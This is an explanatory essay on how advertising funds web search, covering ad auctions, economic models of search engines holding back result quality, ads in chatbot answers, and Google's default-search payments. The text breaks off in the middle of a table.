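# Advertising-funded web search and its chat challengers: incentives, competition and answer quality

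## How clicks on ads came to pay for web search, 1998 to 2007

A web search engine takes a few typed words (the query) and returns links to relevant web pages. The large engines are free to use because advertisers cover the cost, mainly by buying search ads, which are paid links or product listings shown in response to a query. Advertisers spent more than $150 billion in 2021 to reach users of general search engines, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which found Google to be an unlawful monopolist. Google handled 80% of American queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. Since late 2022, people have also been able to put many of the same questions to chat products built on language models, such as ChatGPT. Some of these products now carry ads as well.

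A firm that earns its money from ad clicks and has few serious rivals may gain little from improving its free search results, and might even lose by it. The question is whether this incentive has held back the quality of web search, and whether competition from chat products changes the answer.

The word "complacency" is often used for three different things. The first is under-investment in quality, where a firm deliberately supplies less quality than would best serve users, given what quality costs, because supplying more would not raise its profit. White (2008), in *Search Engines*, modelled an engine that would hold quality down even if raising it were free. The second is the replacement effect, where a dominant firm has less incentive than a newcomer to launch a new product because the product would displace profits the firm already earns. The third is organisational inertia, where habit,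 layers of approval and past success slow a firm down without any calculation on its part, even when moving faster would be profitable.

Different evidence would support each explanation. Records of managers shelving an improvement because it reduced ad revenue would point to under-investment. A finished product held back until a rival launched one would fit the replacement effect, though sincere worry that the product was unreliable would look much the same from outside. Inertia should show up as profit the firm could have made but did not. None of these explanations may hold. The court that ruled against Google's contracts also called its search engine the best in the industry and credited part of its success to skilled engineers and steady innovation.

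### How an engine finds and ranks pages

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. A program called a crawler starts from a list of websites, copies their pages, then follows the links to more pages and copies those too. The web keeps changing, so the crawler never finishes. From these copies the engine builds an index, which records the pages on which each word appears, much like the index of a book. When a query arrives, the engine corrects the spelling and adds synonyms. It then pulls tens of thousands of pages from the index, scores some hundreds of them closely and shows the best ten or so.

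Ranking is where engines of the 1990s did badly. They relied largely on matching keywords, which website owners could easily exploit. In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype named Google that used the links between pages as well. The two were doctoral students at Stanford, and their index held 24 million pages. Their measure of a page's importance, PageRank, treats a link as a kind of citation:

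PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links leaving page T, and d is a constant, usually set at 0.85. A link therefore counts for more if it comes from a page that ranks high and for less if that page links to many others, and the formula has no term for money.

The links that such a ranking produces are called organic results. Search ads appear beside or above them under a label (currently "Sponsored" on Google) and compete with them for the user's attention. The search engine earns money when a user clicks an ad, but not when they click an organic result.

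### The founders' warning

In an appendix on advertising, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". A search for "cellular phone" on their own prototype returned, near the top, a study of how phone calls distract drivers, because the web's link structure indicated that it was important. They argued that a search engine selling ads to phone companies would have difficulty justifying that result to them.

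In their other case, a major search engine, which they did not name, failed to return a large airline's home page to people who searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that query. A better engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the revenue. Economists would call this loss of paid clicks to better unpaid results revenue cannibalisation. Brin and Page reasoned more generally that the better an engine is, the fewer ads its users need. They conceded a large exception for advertisers that want customers to switch products or have something new to sell, because better unpaid results would not replace those ads.

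The appendix is thin evidence. The airline story suggests deliberate neglect only if engines of the time could normally find a company by its name, and Brin and Page reported elsewhere in the same paper that only one of the top four commercial engines could find its own page in a search for its name. Bad technology explains the missing home page about as well as bad incentives do. Their remark about detection has lasted better. An engine could add a small bonus to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from those of competitors, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Brin and Page, who left Stanford and founded a company that same year, concluded that the world needed a competitive engine that was transparent and academic.

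### From paid listings to an auction

Web advertising then consisted of banners. Sites charged for every thousand times a banner was shown, whether or not anyone clicked, under individually negotiated contracts that typically started at a few thousand dollars a month (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*).

Open Text tried selling places in its search results in 1996 and gave up after an outcry. Brin and Page considered the practice worse than ordinary advertising because users could not tell whether a site deserved its position or had bought it, but Search Engine Land's *2000 In Review* describes Open Text's paid listings as clearly marked and separate from the rest.

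GoTo.com, which opened in 1998, openly sold placement in its search results. It listed the highest bidders first, then sites its editors liked, then sites that paid nothing, and it showed users the price of each listing, according to Entrepreneur's *Pay To Play*. Internet News' *And Now a Pay to Play Search Directory* reported at the launch that its chief executive, Jeffrey Brewer, defended this as letting the marketplace decide relevance. The argument has some merit, because GoTo charged sites only for visits. A site lost money on visitors who did not want what it sold, so it had reason to bid only on relevant words. This may work tolerably well for a user shopping for a car, but it does not help one looking for a study of phones and driving, which nobody would pay to promote.

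GoTo's paid listings were popular with businesses. The company claimed 10,000 advertisers in 1999, according to Internet News' *GoTo.com Claims 10,000 Advertisers*, and more than 32,000 by the end of 2000. It also began supplying paid listings to other search engines, and eventually every major one except Google used them. Some of these partners were less open than GoTo about which results were paid. In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that seven companies, including AltaVista and Microsoft, were mixing paid listings into their results without clear disclosure.

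*Paid Placement Strategies for Internet Search Engines* (Bhargava and Feng, 2002) describes that complaint and models the dilemma. In the model, a search engine can earn fees from sites that want prominence, but each paid placement makes the service less credible and drives away some users, along with the other revenue they bring. The engine therefore profits most by taking less placement revenue than it could. When each user is worth more to the engine, it relies less on paid placement, because it loses more revenue when users leave. So the profit motive can limit paid placement as well as encourage it, at least while users have somewhere else to go.

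GoTo's auction also had a technical fault, because each advertiser paid exactly what it had bid. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two ad slots, one drawing 200 clicks an hour and the other 100, and three advertisers to whom a click is worth $10, $4 and $2. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot. The $10 advertiser then needs to bid only $2.02 to take the top slot. The $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each other by a cent. At a little over $3.00, the $4 advertiser does better by dropping back to $2.01 and taking the lower slot. Its rival then cuts its own bid to $2.02 and the climb starts again, so no set of bids is stable. Advertisers bought software to adjust their bids automatically, and if only one of them had a fast robot, the engine's revenue could stay near $2 a click however much the clicks were worth.

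Google launched its AdWords programme in 2000 and a pay-per-click version, AdWords Select, in February 2002. *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz, 2024) describes two changes that Google made to GoTo's design. Google ranked ads by bid multiplied by a quality score, which was at first just the estimated chance of a click, and it charged each advertiser only what was needed to stay ahead of the next one. GoTo, by then renamed Overture and later part of Yahoo, also adopted the new pricing rule but continued to rank ads by bid alone.

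### The generalised second-price auction, step by step

Economists call the result a generalised second-price auction. It runs afresh each time someone types a query that advertisers have bid on:

1. Each advertiser has stated in advance the most it will pay for a click.
2. The engine estimates each ad's click-through rate, the share of times that users would click it if it appeared in the top slot.
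3. It multiplies bid by click-through rate to get a score, and fills the slots in order of score.
4. If a user clicks, the advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have kept its place. That is the next advertiser's score divided by its own click-through rate. (In practice engines add a cent.)

Suppose three advertisers want two slots.

| Advertiser | Bid | Expected click-through rate | Score | Slot | Price per click |
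|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $3 | 10% | 0.30 | First | 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = $2.00 |
| A | $4 | 5% | 0.20 | Second | 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = $1.60 |
| C | $2 | 4% | 0.08 | None | Nothing |

Under Google's rule, A offers the most for a click but comes second, because users click B's ad twice as often. Suppose that an ad in the second slot draws half the clicks it would get in the first. Over a thousand such queries, B receives 100 clicks and A receives 25, and the engine collects $240. If the engine ranked by bid alone, A would be first at $3.00 a click and B second at $2.00, with 50 clicks each, and the engine would collect $250. At these bids, Google's rule therefore produces a quarter more clicks and slightly less money. Advertisers would soon change their bids, but the example shows that the rule rewards ads that users want as well as high bids.

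In an ordinary second-price auction for a single item, the best plan is to bid what the item is worth to you, because your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay. Google appealed to this theory, and to the Nobel Prize behind it, in its advertising materials. With more than one slot, however, bidding your true value is not always best, because an advertiser that loses the top slot can still win a lower one. If a click is worth $3 to B, bidding that amount wins it the first slot, where it makes $1.00 on each of 100 clicks, or $100. If it bids $1.50 instead, its score falls to 0.15, which puts it behind A but ahead of C. It then pays only $0.80 a click and makes $2.20 on each of 50 clicks, or $110, which is $10 more than it makes by bidding its true value.

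How often this happens depends on how steeply clicks fall from one slot to the next. Edelman and colleagues again use advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2, this time with two slots that draw 200 and 199 clicks. If the $10 advertiser bids honestly, it gets the top slot at $4 a click and makes a profit of $1,200. If it bids $3, it gets the lower slot at $2 a click and makes $1,592. When the lower slot draws only 100 clicks, the $3 bid makes $800, less than honest bidding.

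The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism makes honest bidding always the best strategy by charging each advertiser for the harm its presence does to the others. With slots of 200 and 100 clicks, the $10 advertiser would owe $400 for pushing the $4 advertiser down a slot and $200 for pushing the $2 advertiser off the page. The total is $600, compared with the $800 it pays under Google's rule. Edelman and colleagues suggest that Google and Yahoo kept the simpler auction partly because Vickrey-Clarke-Groves is hard to explain to advertisers and would bring in less revenue until advertisers raised their bids.

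Edelman and colleagues found that strategic bidding can settle at sets of bids where no advertiser would want to trade places, at the going prices, with the one directly above it. At every such set of bids, the engine earns at least as much as it would under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves with honest bids. Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, independently reached much the same theory and checked it against a sample of 2,425 Google auctions from one day. He had to adjust the ad-quality figures by an average of 5.8% to make the bids fit the theory. That is a close fit, but outsiders could not examine the proprietary data, and Varian, who became Google's chief economist, was close to the company.

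He estimated that, for one keyword, a click was worth about a dollar to advertisers, who were paying about fifty cents. If that was at all typical, advertisers kept a large share of the value, and Google had room to raise prices, as the court found it later did. The formula has also changed. The version in the court record multiplies the bid by the click-through rate, then subtracts a term for "blindness", which tries to account for the cost to Google when an ad teaches people to ignore future ads.

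### Where the money comes from

By 2005 this auction produced more than 98% of Google's $6.14 billion in revenue. An engine's search revenue is the product of five quantities:

Revenue = queries × share of queries with ads × ads per query with ads × click-through rate × cost per click

To continue the earlier example, suppose 200 of 1,000 queries carry two ads each. Users see 400 ads and click 6.25% of them, which makes 25 clicks. At an average of $1.92 a click, the search engine earns $48, or 4.8 cents per query, including those without ads. Real clicks cost less in the early years. UC Davis' *A Look Back* gives an average of about 40 cents in 2003, and at that price the same 25 clicks would bring in $10.

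The factors affect one another. A search engine can increase its ad load, the number and prominence of ads per query, but the extra slots are in worse positions and go to weaker bidders, and users who see too many poor ads may stop looking at ads.

The court found that about 80% of Google's queries show no ads, and Microsoft's chief executive said that 20 to 30% of Bing queries are commercial and carry ads. In 2000, GoTo's chief executive had claimed that nearly half of all queries had to do with commerce. GoTo had an interest in a high figure, but its figure also measured something different, since a query can concern a purchase without any advertiser wanting to bid on it. Google itself judges commercial intent by whether someone will pay for the ad.

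All search-ad revenue therefore comes from about a fifth of queries, and within that fifth the price of a click depends on how much a customer is worth to the advertiser. If one click in fifty leads to a sale, an insurer that makes $400 from a new policyholder can afford up to $8 a click, while a shop that makes $4 on a pair of socks can afford up to 8 cents. Clicks are worth buying because of their timing. Someone who types "tennis racquet" is probably thinking of buying one now, and according to a Google document in the court record, that search is a much stronger signal than anything the person searched for three days earlier or read the day before. A question about the causes of the First World War doesn't suggest that the person wants to buy anything, but the search engine still has to answer it at its own expense.

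Better organic results can affect ad revenue in two ways. They attract queries, but on pages with ads they may also take clicks away from the ads. If an improvement reduces paid clicks per query by a tenth, the engine needs 11% more queries to break even. In its early years, Google could seek those queries from users of Yahoo and AltaVista. By 2020 it had 89% of queries in the United States, and winning all the rest would have added only about 12%. Nearly all of the gain would therefore have had to come from existing users searching more, or from users it would otherwise have lost to sites such as Amazon.

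The other four-fifths of queries bring in no paid clicks, so the incentive in the 1998 airline story does not apply to them. An engine that skimped on those answers would save money on producing them, but people who got poor answers might take their profitable queries to another engine as well.

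## Economic models of why a search engine may hold back quality, 2008 to 2016

Brin and Page explained how a better search engine might earn less from ads. From 2008, economists turned the idea into mathematical models that specified the goals and options of users, advertisers and search engines. In several of these models, an engine can profit from holding back quality even when better results would cost it nothing to produce. The models show the conditions under which this would be profitable, but not whether any real engine does it.

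A simple invented example contains most of the logic. Let q stand for the quality of an engine's organic results, from 0 for the worst it could offer to 1 for the best it knows how to produce, and suppose that every level costs the same. Better results attract more visits, so the engine gets 60 + 40q visits a day. They also leave users with less need for ads, so the share of visits that lead to an ad click is 0.20 − 0.10q. If each click earns $1, then

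Revenue = (60 + 40q) × (0.20 − 0.10q) = 12 + 2q − 4q²

| Quality | Visits | Share clicking an ad | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20% | $12.00 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 17.5% | $12.25 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 15% | $12.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | $10.00 |

Revenue peaks at q = 0.25. If the engine moved from there to its best results, it would gain 30 visits a day and lose $2.25.

Now suppose users care more about quality, so visits are 20 + 80q. The best results still attract 100 visits, but the worst attract only 20. Revenue becomes 4 + 14q − 8q² and peaks at q = 0.875, which is still below full quality. However, the engine makes only about 13 cents a day more there than it would at q = 1, and a small risk of bad publicity could outweigh that gain.

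The incentive to improve quality depends on how fast users leave when quality falls and how many paid clicks better results displace. An improvement raises revenue if it increases visits by a larger percentage than it lowers ad clicks per visit. Weak displacement can be enough to meet this condition. If the click share were 0.20 − 0.05q, even the engine with the less demanding users (60 + 40q visits) would earn the most at full quality, $15 a day.

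Outsiders can't easily measure either quantity. On the loss of users, *Appendix I*, a document on search quality by the UK competition authority, describes quality as the main thing on which search engines compete for users, and says relevance is generally considered the most important part of quality. This suggests that users respond to quality, but doesn't show how strongly. Google investigated how strongly they respond in an experiment in 2020.

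There is better public evidence that paid and unpaid clicks displace each other. Edelman and Lai (2016), in *Design of Search Engine Services*, studied a period when Google showed different results to people making similar searches. Where Google displayed its own Flight Search service prominently, clicks on ads rose by more than half, and clicks on organic results fell by about the same number. So the design of a page can move a large number of clicks from free links to paid ones. The finding does not show whether those users ended up with worse flights.

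Time also matters, because users need a while to notice a decline. Suppose the engine in the example drops overnight from full quality to 0.25. Until anyone leaves, it still has 100 visits, and revenue rises from $10 to $17.50. If its users are the less demanding ones, visits then settle at 70 and revenue at $12.25, so the cut raises revenue even in the long run. If they are the more demanding ones, visits fall to 40 and revenue to $7. A firm that expects to be in business for decades has good reason to avoid that loss, even though its revenue would be much higher for the first few months.

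### A monopolist that could improve for free

White's 2008 model has one search engine, many merchants selling the same product, and users who might want it. Searching is more trouble for some users than for others, and they learn what the product is worth to them only by searching. Merchants pay the engine a flat fee to advertise. The more merchants there are, the lower the price they can charge.

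By setting its fee, the engine controls how many merchants advertise and, indirectly, the price of the product. It gains when merchants make large profits, because it collects those profits as fees. But if users expect high prices, fewer will search. White shows that the engine earns the most by allowing some competition among merchants. In the simplest case, where users' search costs and valuations are spread evenly, it admits three advertisers.

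White then adds organic results. Raising their quality costs the engine nothing, but it means showing more relevant links, which lead to sellers. Some go to merchants who have not paid the engine. Others go to informational sites, which need revenue and so tend to sell the product themselves or carry ads for someone who does. Both kinds of link bring in more sellers to compete for the same buyers, and the engine collects nothing from these added sellers.

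Suppose the page leads to four sellers. If all four pay, the engine takes all of their profits. If one appears for free, the engine takes three-quarters, so the free link is worth showing only if it makes the page useful enough to bring in a third more users. In White's model, the engine adds free sellers until the ratio of free to paying sellers equals the percentage by which users increase when free sellers increase by 1%. If users increase by half a percent, the engine shows one free seller for every two that pay. The engine gives away some advertising to attract users, but it stops before quality reaches its maximum.

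*Is Google the next Microsoft?*, another early paper, calls the same mechanism a "substitution" effect. It also concludes that a search engine has reason to keep competitors out of its organic results, as well as to make those results less useful.

White's argument concerns queries where someone is selling something, and hardly applies to a question about the causes of the First World War. The 2013 journal version is also more guarded about quality in general. In it, White first considers improvements that cost money, such as faster servers, and finds that a monopolist may spend too much or too little on them. The engine bases its spending on users who are unsure whether to search at all, because only they respond to an improvement. It may therefore spend too much on changes that matter most to hesitant novices, while it has little to gain from changes that matter most to experts who would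 use it anyway. The economist Michael Spence found the same distortion in ordinary monopolies in 1975, so advertising does not cause it.

White also suggests that the model may explain why Wikipedia so often appears near the top of organic results. Its pages are useful and carry no ads, so they attract users without sending them to rival sellers. But an engine run solely for its users' benefit might well rank Wikipedia just as high, so the pattern does little to distinguish the two motives.

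### Two engines competing for the same users

White's engine has no rivals. With a second engine, users can go to whichever has the better results. Taylor (2013), in *Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines*, found that this competition helps but does not always solve the problem. An earlier version, with the full workings, is a chapter of Taylor's thesis, *Essays on New Internet Marketplaces*.

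In the basic model, two engines each show one organic link and the same ad. Each link has some chance of meeting a user's need. The engines cannot change the ad's chance, but they can set the organic link's chance anywhere up to a technical maximum, at no cost. Users know how good the links are, much as regular searchers learn what to expect. Visiting an engine and clicking a link each take some effort, so users try the more promising link first and stop when they have what they want. An engine earns money only when someone clicks its ad.

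Suppose the ad meets the need of 60% of users, and both engines have set their organic links to do the same. Users then have no reason to prefer either engine or either type of link, so say they split evenly between the engines and try the ad first. Out of 100 users, each engine gets 50 ad clicks. If one engine now makes its organic link slightly better, all 100 users go there first, but they also click the organic link first. About 60 of them find what they need, and only 40 go on to the ad, so the engine has twice as many visitors but ten fewer ad clicks. Making the organic link worse wouldn't help either, because everyone would then start at the rival. Both engines therefore stay at 60%, even if they could reach 95% at no cost.

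This outcome depends on the ad satisfying enough users. If it satisfied only 30% of them, an engine that improved its organic link would get about 70 ad clicks instead of 50, and competition would raise the quality of both engines. The outcome is also harder to sustain with more engines. With five, each gets only 20 of the 100 clicks, so one of them will improve its organic link unless the ad satisfies at least 80% of users. A monopolist has no rivals to take users from. Taylor finds that a monopolist makes its organic link no better than the ad, and usually worse, so that users try the ad first.

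In this model, easier switching between engines can lower quality, although it is normally considered good for competition. An engine gains from attracting users who find switching a nuisance, because they will stay and try the ad if the organic link fails them. Users who switch easily may try the other engine's organic link instead. Suppose the ad satisfies 30% of users and visiting an engine takes as much effort as clicking a link. If both organic links satisfied more than 60%, disappointed users would go to the rival before trying the ad, so neither engine gains by going above that level. If visiting an engine took half as much effort, the limit would drop to 45%.

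Loyalty also limits quality. Taylor considers users who each find one engine more convenient, perhaps because they have bookmarked it or use its email. A default, the engine that a browser or device uses unless the user changes it, would have a similar effect. When an engine improves its organic results, it wins over only some of its rival's users but loses ad clicks among all of its own. Quality therefore stops rising at some point, however good the technology is. If the ad satisfies 5% of users, the engines can settle on organic links that satisfy about 30%, even if they could satisfy nearly everyone. If the ad satisfies much more than 10%, the organic links satisfy only as many users as the ad does.

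These results rest on some strong assumptions. In Taylor's main cases, the ad alone is worth the trouble of a search, so bad organic results never cause anyone to give up on search engines or go straight to a shop. Taylor acknowledges that if enough people would otherwise stay away, even a monopolist might make its organic links better than its ads. The model also leaves out competition to develop better technology, in which an engine that falls behind may not catch up.

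In *In Google We Trust?*, Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2013) raise another objection to Taylor's model, in which each search engine shows only one ad and cannot use what it knows about relevance to choose that ad. Burguet and colleagues argue that organic results would be superfluous without those restrictions, presumably because an engine that knew the best link could sell that link's place. Taylor's model is more useful for showing that competition need not produce the best possible results than for describing how Google and Bing choose theirs.

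### Less relevant ads and longer searches

An engine could also profit from poor ads. In *A Simple Model of Search Engine Pricing*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2011) leave out organic results and consider a monopolist that sets a single price per click. Any firm willing to pay that price can join the pool of advertisers. Some firms are relevant to more users than others. Users visit firms one at a time, and each visit takes some effort, until they find a product that suits them well enough.

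If the engine set a high price per click, only the most relevant firms could afford to advertise. Users would then find something suitable with fewer clicks, and firms would have to charge lower prices because users could easily find a good alternative. A lower price per click lets in less relevant firms, which waste some of the users' time.

In one of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples, some firms are relevant to every user and the rest to only half of them. The search engine earns more by admitting both kinds than by admitting only the better firms if the better firms make up less than about a quarter of the total. If they make up a tenth, the formulas imply that admitting both kinds lowers the price per click by 9% but makes users click 35% more often before they buy, so the engine's revenue rises by 23%. Users also pay 35% more for the product. Eliaz and Spiegler add that charging users for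 access would weaken the engine's incentive to admit less relevant firms but would not always remove it.

Google's auction differs from this because its quality score makes an irrelevant advertiser bid more for the same position. *Position Auctions with Consumer Search* (2011), by Susan Athey and Glenn Ellison, gives a more favourable account of ads under an auction. A firm whose product suits more of the people searching makes more sales per click, so it can afford a higher bid. Users who understand this infer that the ads near the top are likely to be better, so they start there. Ads are then useful results, and a click on one does not necessarily mean that the page served the user poorly.

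How far a search engine holds back quality depends on whether the merchants that can pay most are also the ones users would choose. Burguet and colleagues consider a case where one merchant has the product users like best, but another can outbid it because its slightly worse product has a higher profit margin. The engine could correct for this by discounting the second merchant's bids, but it may not discount them enough because it collects part of the merchants' profits.

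*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007; journal version 2011) treats the question more generally. It opens with the examples of shopping malls, which place the most popular stores far apart, and supermarkets, which keep milk and bread at the back. In its model, an intermediary earns money on every visit to either of two stores. Each consumer likes one store better but does not know which one. The intermediary does know, and it decides how often to send people to the right store first.

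Suppose that the right store is worth 80 cents to each of 100 people and the wrong store is worth 20 cents. Each visit takes time and trouble, which people value at amounts spread evenly from nothing to $1. If the intermediary always sends people to the right store first, 80 of them use it. The 20 who mind a visit least go to both stores, and the other 60 go to one. If it sends a quarter of people to the wrong store first, only 68 find it worth using, but more of them visit both stores.

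Whether diverting people is profitable depends on what the intermediary earns from each visit. If both stores pay it $1 a visit, it makes $100 whether or not it diverts people. If the store that people like less pays $2, diverting them to it raises revenue from $120 to $132. If that store pays 50 cents, revenue falls from $90 to $84. A search engine earns money from clicks on ads but nothing from clicks on organic results. Hagiu and Jullien point out that the eleventh organic result on Google, which was on the second page, was much harder to reach than an ad on the first page, even if the organic result was more relevant.

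The intermediary has to announce how reliable it will be and keep to that level. If users could not observe its reliability, it would have an incentive to divert more of them than it had promised. Users would expect this, and its recommendations would become worthless. This is the most careful version of the argument that a long-lived firm keeps quality up to protect its future visits. A reputation for good results can serve as the promise, but only if users can tell when the engine breaks it. Burguet and colleagues doubt that users can tell quickly, and list habit, small switching costs and delays in noticing lower quality among the factors that weaken competition between engines. *When Competition Fails to Optimize Quality* (Stucke and Ezrachi, 2016) reaches a similarly qualified view from competition law. It identifies three conditions that are all necessary for an engine to degrade its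 results, but not sufficient even together.

Hagiu and Jullien later found, in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, that platforms charging users for access have weaker incentives to divert them. A platform that relies on subscriptions loses a fee when a user leaves.

### Distorting results on pages without ads

The models described so far concern queries on which a search engine can sell ads. Burguet and colleagues found that an engine also has a reason to distort some results on pages that carry no ads.

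The model includes publishers, such as news sites, which earn money from display ads beside their articles. People who use the search engine click organic results to find something to read and search ads to find something to buy. A merchant can reach the same buyer through either kind of ad, so publishers compete with the engine for merchants' money even though they depend on the engine for readers.

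Readers are more attentive to a page that interests them and to the ads on it. Suppose half of readers notice a display ad on a page they wanted, but only a fifth notice one on a page they did not want. If a search engine sends 100 people to the right page, display ads reach 50 of them. If it sends 20 of the 100 to the wrong page, display ads reach only 44. Merchants who want to reach the other 56 need search ads, and they will pay more for them. The engine could also favour publishers that show no ads, such as the BBC or Wikipedia.

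As in the other models, the engine has to weigh this against the users it would lose. It also has to weigh it against other ways of making money from worse results, since distorting one kind of result makes distorting another less attractive. For example, Burguet and colleagues predict that when publishers target display ads better, the engine's organic results get worse and its search ads become more relevant.

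A search engine's incentive to distort organic results also depends on whose display ads it sells. If it sold all of the publishers' display ads, and the publishers were much alike, distorting the results would damage its own business, so the results would improve. If it sold ads for only some of the publishers, it would gain by steering readers to those and away from the rest. Google was in the second position, since it owned YouTube and had a large business selling ads on other companies' sites.

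This is the least direct of the mechanisms, and probably the hardest for an engine to exploit. The engine would have to make results worse for readers now to weaken display advertising across the web. The effect on its own ad prices would be small and slow, and it would share the benefit with every other seller of search ads, though a near-monopolist would keep most of it.

### When one generated answer replaces the list

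In all of these models, users choose among links or stores. An answer generated by a language model may leave them with no need to click anything, so it could draw more clicks away from a nearby ad than links did. But most informational queries show no ads. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found search ads on only 2.16% of 7,583 results pages where Google placed a generated answer above its links. The sample contained few shopping queries, where ads are most common.

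If a search engine puts ads inside its answer, it no longer separates paid from unpaid results, and it chooses what the answer contains instead of which links to show. *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024) proposes an auction in which a platform blends its answer with each candidate ad, and advertisers bid for the blended versions. In White's and Taylor's models, a user can skip the ad and click the organic link, but in this auction the ad is part of the only answer the user gets. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) addresses the damage this might do to the text by excluding ads that take more from the value of the answer than they add.

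Better answers might even increase ad revenue. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) assumes that they do, on the grounds that a system that understands a request better can also choose a more suitable ad. If this held in the worked example, the share of users who click would rise with q, and the engine would have no reason to hold quality back except its cost. *Monetizing Intelligence* also assumes that better answers cost more to produce, whereas quality is free in Taylor's model and in White's version with unpaid sellers. The assumption about ad revenue could be true of some products and false of others.

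Generated answers nearly reverse the argument about publishers. In the model of Burguet and colleagues, the engine weakens display ads by sending readers to the wrong page. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), which examines visits to Wikipedia, points out that a generated answer comes before the links and can replace the visit. A reader who stops at a good answer doesn't see the publisher's ads, so an engine can now take business from publishers by improving its answers. That removes one reason to make results worse, but it also takes income from the sites that supply the information.

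Users may find it harder to notice a poor generated answer than a poor link. Someone who clicks a bad link can go back and try the next one, and after a few such searches will have some idea of how good the engine is. But a user who asks a chat product for a hotel and gets one suitable suggestion may never learn that there was a better one at the same price. Users in Taylor's model know the average quality of what they get, and those in Hagiu and Jullien's model know how often the intermediary misleads them. If users of generated answers know neither, they will be slower to leave when quality falls, unless they regularly put the same question to more than one product.

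## Why rival search engines stayed small, 2009 to 2022

A search engine that lets its quality slip loses money only if users leave, and few of Google's users left between 2009 and 2022. Bing, which Microsoft launched in 2009, never handled more than 12% of American queries. By 2020 it had about 6% overall and 1.3% on mobile devices, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, an engine that promises more privacy, each had about 2% overall and took their results from Bing, so Americans had only two full indexes of the web to choose from.

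Cost kept most newcomers out. In 2020 Google estimated that reproducing its search infrastructure would cost Apple about $20 billion. Google spent $8.4 billion that year running its search engine and $11.1 billion on its search ad business, while Bing earned only $7.7 billion from search ads.

Cost does not explain why Bing stayed small. Microsoft invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, and the court found that Bing's quality on desktop computers was about equal to Google's, yet Google still had 84% of desktop queries.

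### What Google paid for

Most people search from a box that came with their phone or browser, and Google paid to be the engine behind it. It paid other companies $7.1 billion for default positions in 2014, according to The Daily Beast, and $26.3 billion in 2021. The 2021 figure comes from the testimony of Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible for search and advertising, as reported in Reuters' *Google paid $26 billion to be default search engine in 2021* (2023). Over those seven years, the payments rose from 15% to 18% of search revenue.

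Google paid Apple the most, an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Their first contract, in 2002, gave Apple no share of revenue and left it free to offer other engines. Around 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might replace it, so it offered Apple a share of ad revenue for making Google the default. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be free to choose other engines while still collecting its share, and Google refused both times.

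Google let Android phone makers use its apps, including its app store, for free if they put its search box on the home screen. Under separate contracts, it paid phone makers and mobile networks the most for devices that came with no rival search engine. By the court's count, about half of all American queries went through defaults covered by Google's contracts: 28% on Apple devices, 19.4% on Android and 2.3% in other browsers such as Firefox. Another 20% came through Google's Chrome browser on devices where people had downloaded it themselves.

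In 2015, Microsoft tried to outbid Google to make Bing Apple's default search engine. It offered Apple 90% of Bing's revenue, worth a little under $20 billion over five years, and then 100%. It also offered to sell Bing to Apple. Apple expected about $40 billion from Google over the same period. Google had concluded in a study called "Alice in Wonderland" that Microsoft would have to hand over 122% of Bing's revenue to match the 33.75% that Google was then paying. By Google's estimate, for every $100 that Google earned as Apple's default, Bing would have earned only about $28, less than the $33.75 that Google paid Apple.

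Part of that gap probably came from the ad auction, because an engine with fewer bidders tends to earn less from the same query. Apple also thought Bing's results were worse. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who handled the negotiations, testified that there was "no price that Microsoft could ever offer" to make Apple switch.

Paying to become a browser's default could also make a search engine worse. Yahoo replaced Google as the default in Firefox in 2014 by promising Mozilla, the browser's developer, at least $375 million a year. Yahoo put more ads on its results pages to cover the payment, and Mozilla went back to Google in 2017, partly because users were getting poorer service.

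### How far a default moves people

When Firefox switched its default search engine to Yahoo, Google's share of searches in the browser fell by about 20 percentage points, to between 60% and 70%. Most searches still went to Google, even though users had to change a setting or go to Google's site. In a later test, Mozilla moved a small sample of desktop users to Bing. About 36% switched away from Bing, most of them within a day. These users searched more than those who stayed, so Bing kept a smaller share of searches than of users.

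People are less likely to change the default search engine on phones, where screens are small and settings harder to find. Replacing Google's search box with Bing's on an Android phone took ten steps. In 2016 Google estimated that if it lost Apple's default it would recover 70% of the affected searches on Mac computers but only 30% on iPhones. In 2015 Google researchers interviewed 26 iPhone users after quietly changing their search engine to Bing, and found that 12 had not noticed.

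Evidence from Windows computers supports both sides. Microsoft's own browser, now called Edge, comes with Bing as the default, yet Google handles 80% of searches on Windows and already did when Chrome was new. On Edge itself, Bing handles 80% of searches. The court saw this as evidence of the default's power but accepted that some Edge users simply like Microsoft's products. Bing's share on Edge probably exaggerates the default's effect, because people who strongly prefer Google are more likely to have left Edge for Chrome.

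### An experiment with desktop users

Data on who uses which engine cannot show whether people choose it out of habit or preference, so Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) changed people's choices at random in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them normally used Google, and the researchers divided these Google users into four main groups.

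| Group | People | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% |
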